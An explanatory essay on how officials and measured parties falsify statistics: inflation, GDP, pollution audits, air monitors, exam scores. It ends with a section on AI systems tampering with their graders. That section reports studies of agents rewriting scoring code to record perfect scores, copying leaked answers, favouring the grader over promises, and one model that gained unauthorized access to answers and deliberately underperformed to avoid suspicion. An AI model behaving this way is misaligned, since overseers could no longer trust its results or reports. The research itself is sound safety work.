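Countries with more foreign trade and more democracy had smaller overstatements, and decentralized countries had larger ones. Political openness, here meaning membership of international organisations and treaties, was associated with more overstatement but less understatement. Press freedom had no clear association with either.

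Briviba and colleagues also found no significant link between an office's independence and overstated GDP. The estimate in the table, 0.04, is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The 110 observations are yearly readings from far fewer countries, whose institutions hardly changed, and Briviba and colleagues doubt the quality of the independence scores.

With a different measure of light, a country's total light divided by its area, independence did have a significant association with less understatement (−0.43, standard error 0.11, 100 observations), but still had no significant link with overstatement. This is mild support for independent offices only if the gaps measure manipulation.

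There are good reasons to doubt that the gaps between official and predicted GDP reflect manipulation. The gaps run from −3.5 to 3 in logarithms, so official GDP was as much as 20 times the prediction in some countries and as little as a thirtieth of it in others. No government could get away with exaggerating GDP twentyfold. Excluding countries very close to the prediction, only Estonia switched between overstatement and understatement in seven years. This stability suggests that the gaps mostly reflect lasting features of a country, since manipulation should vary with elections and slumps. Briviba and colleagues, however, find the stability reassuring.

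Country size is probably one of those features. The method compares a country's total GDP with its average brightness. If two identical countries merged, their combined GDP would be double either one's, but the average brightness would stay the same. The merged country would appear to overstate its GDP much more than either original country did, although nobody had changed a figure. This may explain the odd result for political openness, because large countries tend to belong to more organisations and treaties.

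The choice of light measure also affects which countries seem to exaggerate. With average brightness, 110 of the 161 African observations counted as overstatement. With total light divided by area, only 61 did, so at least 49 observations switched from overstatement to understatement. When Briviba and colleagues analyzed overstatement and understatement together using the second measure, independence was associated with higher GDP relative to light. That could mean less understatement, more overstatement, or that countries with independent offices produce more for each unit of light.

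Martinez's method avoids much of this problem because it compares changes within countries, which removes lasting differences in size or climate. It's hard to apply to statistical offices, however, because their independence seldom changes. Martinez's draft found no excess growth in autocracies that had signed up to the IMF's stricter standard for publishing data, but governments with honest figures may have been more willing to sign. The study by Briviba and colleagues is therefore little evidence for or against independence laws.

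### Whether the public can correct a false figure

Outside measures protect people only if people know about them and use them. Argentine households evidently did, since from 2007 their inflation expectations in a monthly survey by Torcuato Di Tella University stayed close to the unofficial rate instead of the official one. Cavallo and colleagues examined whether people were ignoring the official figure or adjusting for its bias.

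They assumed that a sensible person would combine three pieces of information:

new estimate = (1 − v − w) × old estimate + v × unofficial rate + w × (official rate + correction)

Here v and w are the weights a person gives to each source, and the correction is how much the person thinks the government understates inflation. Suppose someone's old estimate is 28 percent, the unofficial rate is 25 and the official rate is 10. If the correction is 10 points and the weights are 0.3 and 0.2, the new estimate is 0.5 × 28 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 20, or 25.5 percent. The official figure still affects the result, even though the person believes it is false.

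In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues tested this in an online survey of 3,138 Argentines. They told some respondents nothing and told the others, at random, that yearly inflation was about 10, 20 or 30 percent according to either official data or private estimates. They could attribute all three numbers to official data because INDEC's figures disagreed. Its consumer price index showed about 10 percent, its measure of prices across the whole economy about 20, and its wage index, which economists sometimes used as a substitute, about 30. All the respondents then gave their own estimates of inflation over the past year, which averaged:

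| Inflation rate in the message | From official data | From private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Respondents who received no message gave an average estimate of 28.3 percent. Higher official figures raised people's estimates, so they were clearly paying attention to them. But an official figure of 10 percent had almost the same effect as a private figure of 20 percent, and an official 20 percent had almost the same effect as a private 30 percent. On average, respondents added back roughly the 10 points by which the official index had been too low.

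The sample wasn't typical of Argentina. About 61 percent of respondents had a degree, compared with 16 percent of adults nationally, and 24 percent had voted for President Fernández de Kirchner, who had won 54 percent of the vote. Educated opponents of the government were probably better than most people at correcting its figures. Cavallo and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for differences in the sample, but adjustment can't fully correct for the absence of the kinds of people who don't join online polls.

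The Argentine error was also unusually easy to correct for, because it had stayed near 10 points for years and several unofficial indexes showed its size. If the error had changed unpredictably, people would have had more trouble knowing how much to add to the official figure.

People also reacted more to bad news than to good. Compared with a private estimate of 20 percent, an estimate of 30 raised respondents' answers by 5.9 points, while an estimate of 10 lowered them by 2.5. If people reacted equally in both directions, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time. The same seemed to happen during the price controls of 2013, when actual inflation fell but households kept expecting about 30 percent.

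Part of the reason may be that shoppers hadn't noticed. Interviewers working for Cavallo and colleagues questioned people leaving four branches of a Buenos Aires supermarket chain and scanned their receipts. The prices of controlled products had risen by an average of 1.9 percent in a year and those of other products by 21.7 percent, but shoppers remembered similar increases for both, and the increases they remembered were too large.

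Voters may be easier to deceive about growth than about prices. Chan and colleagues compared official growth with night lights in 132 countries from 1992 to 2008. In democracies, each percentage point of apparent exaggeration preceded a rise of about half a point in the share of people intending to vote for the government. They found no such effect in autocracies. This can still be consistent with the Argentine result, since people see prices every time they shop but have no everyday experience of GDP. Night lights also miss some real growth, and voters may have been rewarding that growth.

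People may distrust official figures even after tampering has stopped, or when there was none. In a separate survey, Cavallo and colleagues found that 32 percent of Americans distrusted official inflation figures, and that these people expected inflation to be about 50 percent higher than others did. The distrustful group may have been correcting for an error that didn't exist. UCLA Anderson Review's *Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics* points out that honest governments may therefore have to persuade people that their figures are genuine.

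Knowing the true inflation rate also did little to help holders of Argentina's inflation-indexed bonds, because INDEC's figure determined their payments.

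## Field experiments on who measures and who pays

Comparisons across countries have revealed little about what independent statistical offices achieve. Case histories can't isolate the effect of one safeguard either, because a government in trouble usually changes several things at once. Researchers can get closer when somebody changes how performance is measured for some factories but not others, or on a known date. Four studies did this with factories in India, cities in China, schools in New York, and clinics and schools in Africa. Only the Indian study was a randomized experiment.

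### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. To limit the conflict of interest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

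These rules did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator reviewed the reports only cursorily because it did not trust them, and industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow them up.

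Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In 2010 the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

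Late in 2010 the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants audited under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect a check. The legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit, with 73 percent in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59 percent of the plants above the limit and only 19 percent in that band.

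Only the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. If the cluster had come from plants cleaning up only as much as they had to, it would have appeared in the colleges' readings too. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some auditors had made clean plants look dirtier than they were, probably because writing down an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring.

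The next table covers all the pollutants. It gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. But auditors working under them still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' measurements.

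Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, so the improvement came from the terms of the job and not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the difference in air pollution could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

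Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, because an honest audit gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator would act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 percent when it was more than ten times the limit.

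The changes came as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor with a generous flat fee could still take a side payment from the plant. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with repeat checks. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. But the bonus started for everyone at once, so something else that happened then could have contributed.

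The experiment also lasted only two years and used money that the researchers had raised. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that in a permanent system, the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors. The plants would have a growing incentive to capture whoever made the repeat checks, for the reasons given in the theory section. Under either set of rules, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. Some disputed that they had to submit one, and others risked a penalty.

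### Air monitors that report to Beijing

The auditors in Gujarat kept the same instruments and methods. China's government changed who received air pollution readings and how quickly. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the data and send them to the central government, which also judged local officials partly on air quality. The central government did not validate the data, so a bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

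Cities had to connect their monitoring stations to a new network by deadlines at the start of 2013 and 2014. The network sends readings to the central government in real time, publishes them hourly and triggers an alert when neighboring stations report conflicting readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the exact date on which each of 123 cities switched over and focuses on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across. Most of the new money bought instruments for pollutants that cities had not measured before, while the PM10 instruments stayed the same, so better instruments could not explain any overnight change in reported PM10.

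Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, which was 35 percent of the average level after automation and a larger percentage of the lower levels cities had reported before. It stayed higher over the following year. Satellite readings of haze and the American consulates' own monitors in five Chinese cities showed no jump at the same dates, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

The jump itself is more certain than its size, which was 28 micrograms in the cities that switched first and 65 in those that switched later. Many cities switched on 1 January, in winter, when Chinese air is dirtiest, so the estimates depend on adjusting for season and weather. Officials might also have chosen dates that would hide earlier underreporting, but the jump was still 57 micrograms in the 84 cities that switched on the central government's deadline.

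Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump separately for the 74 cities with complete enough data. It was clearly positive in 33 of them and averaged 28.2 micrograms across all 74, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and those with dirtier air. It was not clearly related to the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption, which suggests that officials' incentives mattered more than their general honesty.

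The results for other pollutants also suggest this. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent after automation, and sulfur dioxide did not clearly change. Beijing assessed cities by an index that depended on the worst pollutant, which was PM10 more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had little to gain by falsifying the others.

Automation also changed several things at once. The central government and the public received the data immediately, and the network compared neighboring stations. The new system also required readings from more hours of each day, though Greenstone and colleagues found that this did not explain the jump. All these changes took away the local bureau's chance to edit a reading before anyone else saw it.

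The false figures had probably affected people's health, because people who think the air is clean have little reason to buy a mask. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled immediately after automation, though growing publicity about pollution at the time may explain some of that increase.

### Cotton in the samplers

The new network protected readings only after the instruments had taken them. In February 2016, workers moved the monitoring station in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an, to the roof of a university building. A private company maintained the station for the environment ministry, and local officials had no right to enter. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, Li Sen, who was in charge of the district's air quality monitoring, used the move to get a key and memorize the password to the monitors.

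Li Sen and three subordinates then stuffed cotton padding into the instruments' air intakes. They tampered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). Li Sen told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau, He Limin, had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Two of the subordinates deleted surveillance footage.

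Before automation, a bureau could have lowered its figures at a desk. Afterward, its staff needed a key, a password and repeated trips to a roof, and they left physical evidence. Investigators found ten cotton masks in Li Sen's office, five of them cut into pieces. In terms of the worked example, automation raised both the effort needed for each false point (k) and the chance of exposure (p).

Ministry officials in Beijing noticed anomalies in the readings that revealed the tampering. On the evening of 5 March, the Chang'an station's PM10 reading fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, it rose from 188 to 426 in an hour, while readings at the nearby stations barely changed. In Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, one site reported about 15 micrograms of fine particles when other sites in the district reported more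 than four times as much.

Comparing neighboring stations works well for detecting crude tampering at one station. If officials had lowered every reading in the city by a tenth, no station would have stood out. The Xi'an case is weak evidence of how often the network catches tampering, because nobody can count the cases it missed.

Seven people from the two districts received prison sentences of 15 to 22 months in June 2017. He Limin, who argued that he had only acquiesced, was sentenced to 19 months, three fewer than Li Sen. By the time the police acted, the ministry had used the false readings in its ranking of 74 cities for the first quarter of 2016.

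The convictions did not end the practice. In *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*, the journalist Li (2018) reported a later case involving a water truck, after which the ministry admitted that it lacked effective punishments for interfering with its stations. A locked room and an encrypted connection do not prevent this kind of interference, because a monitor surrounded by mist still measures correctly, but the air it measures is no longer typical of the city.

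### Exam graders in New York

To graduate, students at public high schools in New York State had to pass the state's Regents Examinations in five core subjects. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, and a score of 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at each student's school graded the papers. For math and science, the state told schools to regrade any paper that scored from 60 to 64, to make sure the score was accurate.

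*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) analyzed about 1.6 million exams that New York City students took from 2004 to 2010. Students could not aim for exactly 65, a pass mark, because they did not know how their answers would convert into a final score. Without interference, the number of students at each score should therefore form a smooth curve. Dee and colleagues estimated this curve from scores well away from the pass marks, then compared it with the actual number of students at scores near the pass marks.

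Too few students scored just below each pass mark, and too many scored at or slightly above it. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers raised about 44 percent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6 percent of all exams. Careful regrading cannot explain this, because honest corrections would have lowered some scores and raised others well past the pass mark. In math and science, nearly all the surplus was at exactly 55 or 65. In English, where one more point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, the surplus extended to 68.

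The state then changed the rules after the researchers' early analysis became the basis for a Wall Street Journal investigation, according to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016). In 2011 it ordered schools to stop regrading papers that had narrowly failed, and score inflation fell by about 80 percent, even though teachers still graded their own school's papers. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools grade the papers at central sites, and the inflation disappeared.

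New York introduced its safeguards in sequence, which gives better evidence about each one than Gujarat's, which were introduced together. The ban on regrading shows that a second check can make tampering easier. In Gujarat, the colleges rechecked a random sample and had nothing to gain from a low reading. In New York, colleagues in the same school rechecked only the papers that had narrowly failed, so they knew which students needed a few more points.

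But the ban followed public exposure, and some teachers may have stopped because they knew researchers and reporters were examining the scores. The fall in 2011 may therefore overstate the ban's effect. The outside graders who came next had only the remaining fifth of the inflation to remove, but they might have ended all of it if the state had brought them in first.

The teachers' motives do not fit the economic models described earlier, in which people tamper for their own gain. In 2001 and 2002, before federal and city authorities began to rate schools on these exams, teachers inflated about 60 percent of near misses. From 2008 to 2010, when both rating systems were in force, they inflated about 42 percent. In a separate experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam results. Teachers at those schools inflated 41 percent of near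 misses, compared with 44 percent at schools without the bonus.

Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Reducing the pressure on schools, the remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest, would probably have changed little, because these teachers were responding to what the student stood to lose. Outside graders didn't know the students, so they had less reason to spare them.

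Teachers who inflated a student's score out of kindness raised that student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. They also lowered the student's chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without mastering the basic material.

### Records that bring in money

The other studies changed who did the measuring but not the stakes. In Africa, several governments and donors changed the stakes while the same clinics and schools kept the records. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared these records with household surveys, in which interviewers question families directly. A school may receive money for each child who attends, whereas a family has little reason to exaggerate how many of its children do. The official records systematically showed more progress than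 the surveys did.

Sandefur and Glassman give two explanations, which differ in who misled whom. In one, governments misled foreign donors. An aid program rewarded countries for the rates they reported for vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the Center for Global Development, the think tank that published an earlier version of the study, this led to a 5 percent overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries.

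In the other, schools misled their own government. In 2003 Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools. Schools in such a system depend on a government grant for each pupil, so they get more money if they invent pupils. The Center for Global Development reported that the education ministry's records showed a big jump in enrollment that year, but two independent sets of survey figures showed none. The jump was easy to believe because abolishing fees should attract more children.

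This study provides the weakest evidence of the four, because nobody assigned the funding rules at random and the surveys are also flawed. A comment published by the Center for Global Development suggests that both sources may contain enormous errors, and that overworked officials could inflate figures unintentionally. Free schooling might also have led families to enroll children who then rarely attended. Still, ordinary errors would not normally grow just when reporting more pupils began to bring in more money.

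If money did cause the exaggeration, donors and ministries can remedy it by paying according to a survey or a checked sample instead, while leaving the clinics and schools in charge of their records. The surveys in this study revealed the gap, but they could not deter anyone from exaggerating while payments still depended on the official records.

### Who could impose such reforms on a government

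The regulator in Gujarat imposed reform on plants, Beijing imposed it on cities, and New York State imposed it on schools. Each had authority over the party being measured and wanted more accurate figures than it was getting. A national government has no such authority above it, although Greece's lenders came close to being one in 2010.

Some of the reforms would also be hard to copy at the national level. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. A country usually has only one statistical office with the legal powers to demand data and years of experience in handling them, so no other office could take its place. Central grading has no obvious equivalent either, unless one country's statisticians calculated another's figures.

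Random repeat checks look more promising. An outside body could visit a random fifth of the shops in a price index within days of the official collectors and publish any differences. It would need the list of shops, and would have to guard it as carefully as INDEC's technicians did in 2006. A lender could make such checks a condition of a loan, but a government that did not need the loan could refuse them or pressure the people who carried them out.

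Accurate figures might not make the government perform better. In Gujarat, only the plants that feared severe penalties cut their pollution. Governments that report bad figures face voters and lenders, who react less predictably than a regulator that can cut off a plant's electricity. Independence laws alone may also not be enough to keep figures accurate. Statisticians whom no minister can dismiss may still distort a figure out of sympathy for the people it affects, as the New York teachers did without any reward.

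China's air monitors are an example of outside pressure on a national government. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter, and consulates in four other Chinese cities later did the same. Their readings were typically higher than the official ones, and people began to doubt the government's figures. Greenstone and colleagues count this, along with the Beijing Olympics and celebrities' posts about smog, among the reasons the central government revised its air quality standards in 2012 and built the automated network.

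The embassy had no authority over Chinese officials, but it owned its air monitor and they could not dismiss its staff. Air pollution is also unusually easy to measure. Anyone with a monitor can sample a city's air from a single building, while measuring a country's deficit requires access to its government's accounts.

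## AI systems that alter their own graders

Chinese officials could not reach the American embassy's air monitor in Beijing, but many AI systems work in the same folder as the program that scores them. An AI agent is a language model surrounded by code, called a harness, that lets it read and change files and run commands. Developers often put the tests, the scoring script and the logs among those files, so an agent that can edit its own work may also be able to alter how that work is measured.

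*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) points out that SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, keeps its test files in a workspace that the agent can read. This is common practice, and it has a practical reason, since programmers find their mistakes by running tests.

### A button that resets the reward

Early experiments deliberately gave AI systems opportunities to cheat. In 2024, Denison and others trained language models on tasks that were easy to game and found that the models could go on to tamper with their own reward. A more recent experiment with much simpler programs shows how tampering can become established even when it brings no benefit.

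In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained programs to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Each program also had artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Relieving a need earned extra reward, which was supposed to guide the program towards the goal. Metoyer then gave some of the programs a button that set all three needs to zero. Programs learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

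On every layout Metoyer checked, a program could earn more by reaching the goal than by only pressing the button. The extra reward at each step is the fall in total need, so over a whole attempt it adds up to the need at the start minus the need at the end. That total can't exceed the starting need, which was 0.75, and a program that reached the goal could earn more than 0.75. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and still go to the goal.

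The trained programs instead kept acting almost at random. Their accidental presses probably kept the needs near zero, so picking up the key no longer brought the extra reward that would have taught them to do it. The economic models described earlier assume that the measured party finds its best strategy, but these programs did not find theirs. A program can therefore tamper even when its designer has calculated that tampering would be unprofitable.

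Penalizing each button press worked if the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.1, every run succeeded at the task again, but with 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. Testing the reward without the button did not prevent the problem. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that a search through many possible rewards found one that helped programs learn, but their average success rate during training fell from 83 to 14 percent once a reset button was available.

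### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some developers let agents improve themselves by editing their own harness. In each round, the system proposes changes, runs the changed version on some tasks, scores it and decides whether to keep it. Since the harness often includes the scoring and record-keeping code, an edit can raise the score without improving the agent.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the published records of five systems for such edits. In its leading example, most of the change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0, a perfect score, just before the harness saves it.

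They classify each bad edit by the part of the cycle it affects. Execution runs a new version, evaluation scores it, selection decides which versions to keep, recording stores the results, and propagation passes code, records and memory to later rounds. They also classify it by which of seven obligations it breaks:

| Obligation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
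| Representational fidelity | A record matches the result or event it describes |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the procedure that governs it |
| Authorization and access | The agent stays within its permissions |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their required contents |
| Provenance | Each result carries the right source, version and run |
| Completeness | Every required item is present when a judgment depends on it |

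The two-line edit affects recording and breaks representational fidelity. Argentina's statistical office would have failed on completeness by leaving out the prices that had risen fastest.

Nobody knows for certain which edits in the real records are bad, so Wang and colleagues first built a test with known answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert one to five pairs of edits into real changes from three of the systems. The two edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both edits, an auditor could not succeed just by recognizing its style.

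Wang and colleagues then tested eight language models as auditors. When shown particular lines and asked whether they counted as tampering, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4 percent of the time. Finding the tampering lines without help was harder, and the models found between 24.8 and 86.7 percent of them. A small model trained for this task found 83.4 percent but also flagged 81.2 percent of the harmless edits.

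For the real records they chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9 percent of the planted edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. It cost about 3 percent as much to run as the auditor that found the most. Its results were as follows:

| System | What the agents change | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
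| ADAS | Designs for agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Files for a research task | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Sequences of steps for solving tasks | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case, because its agents change the files they work on but do not evolve their own harness.

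### False alarms and honest mistakes

These percentages could be too high, because the 6.3 percent error rate is for a single harmless edit, while the table counts iterations, which can contain many edits. If an iteration had ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48 percent (1 − 0.937¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to look like the bad ones. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted edits, which could make the percentages too low. The number of edits per iteration also affects comparisons between the systems, since a system that rewrites more code in each iteration gives the auditor more to flag.

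The labels also don't depend on the agent's intent or on whether the edit helped it. An edit that accidentally loses half the test results breaks the completeness obligation even if the score falls. Some findings are therefore probably ordinary bugs rather than tampering in the strict sense, which has to raise the score. The study doesn't show how many findings meet that stricter definition.

Luna was worse at classifying bad edits than at finding them. It named the right part of the cycle for 40.2 percent of the planted edits, or a little over half of those it found. Wang and colleagues report that 59 percent of the findings in HyperAgents concerned evaluation, while agents in ADAS most often altered execution, but Luna's classification errors make these profiles tentative. The study is good evidence that self-improving agents often damage their own measurements, but weak evidence of exactly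 how often or in what way.

### Edits that later agents inherit

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Such lasting edits are more like capturing a statistics agency than falsifying a single figure. Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the price index once and benefited from every later release, and an edit to the scoring code can likewise affect every later comparison.

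If an agent solves 60 percent of its tasks and an edit adds 5 false points to its score, it scores 65 and beats an agent without the edit that solves 63 percent. The system keeps the worse agent and builds the next generation from it, so its descendants also get the false points. To displace them, an agent without the edit has to solve more tasks than they do by over 5 percentage points.

Nobody in this example has to want control of the measurement, as Argentina's government did, because selection by score is enough to preserve an edit that tampers with it. But an edit can also survive for other reasons, such as the system never deleting old code. False alarms also accumulate along a line of descent. The persistence that Wang and colleagues found shows that these systems did not clean up early faults, but it does not show that the faults helped the final agents win.

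### Harder tasks, more cheating

Self-improving agents have permission to edit their harness. Thaman's benchmark, published in May 2026, tests agents on ordinary jobs that they could do honestly, such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing missing records. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025.

A program outside the agent's reach recalculated the right answers, and a separate set of rules searched the record of the agent's actions for cheating, so an agent could give the right answer and still be flagged. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions had not mentioned and copied the answers. Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged attempts and found no missed cases.

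Thaman counts six kinds of cheating, and only one of them is changing the code or settings that determine the score. The most common were faking or skipping required steps (31 percent) and using leaked answers (24 percent), so tampering made up at most 24 percent. The benchmark's rates are for all six kinds together. The table gives them for seven of the models, on standard tasks and on harder versions that offered the same opportunities to cheat:

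| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, where an honest solution typically took 23 actions instead of 12. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but the pattern across all the models is not. A model's clean record on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on difficult ones. The census that Campbell considered trustworthy was similarly untested, since it had never been under much pressure.

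Cheating also rose sharply when a job grew from four steps to five. Agents could check their own work in the first four steps, but the grader judged the fifth by criteria they could not see. Thaman thinks shortcuts become more attractive when an agent cannot tell whether its honest work is good enough.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and V3 from the same starting model, using reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and mainly examples of good answers for V3. R1-Zero cheated more than twenty times as often as V3. The two kinds of training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. But among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, those trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also cheated more.

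Thaman also tested a countermeasure. It protected the files that affect scoring, removed access to files the agent did not need, checked each step, and varied the intermediate results so agents could not guess them. Cheating fell from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). Without the answer file, o3 solved the log task honestly.

These measures removed opportunities to tamper but did not change what the models would do if they found another. Thaman expects the measures to become less effective as models find subtler methods. Each attempt in the benchmark lasted at most 15 minutes, while current agents often work for much longer and so have more time to look for such methods.

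### Models that side with the grader

How often a model cheats doesn't show whether it planned the tampering or is repeating a habit that training reinforced. But planned tampering and habit should respond differently when the model's beliefs about the grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in training.

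They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. These were the results:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference, in percentage points |
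|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, although it had learned each time that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the instructions, because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test.

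Another comparison used 14 sets of coding tasks about trivial choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or leaders. Their preferences changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

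The tested versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but for now the evidence for a growing preference for the grader comes mainly from one training run.

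Siding with the grader gives a model a motive for planned tampering, though it is not itself tampering, since a model can please a grader by doing good work. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Soviet factory directors also avoided claiming too much.

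### How a habit spreads in training

Several groups have recently borrowed equations from population genetics to explain why training makes some behaviors more common. In the simplest version, let p be the share of attempts in which a behavior appears. Let d be the extra reward those attempts earn on average, and c a constant for the speed of learning. Then at each step of training:

change in p = c × p × (1 − p) × d

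Suppose c × d is 0.1. A behavior that starts in 1 percent of attempts takes about 46 steps to reach half of them. One that starts in 0.01 percent takes about 92 steps, so making the behavior a hundred times rarer only doubles the time. Making tampering rare before training is therefore weak protection if tampering still earns extra reward. But the behavior cannot spread if p is zero, and it has no advantage if d is zero or negative.

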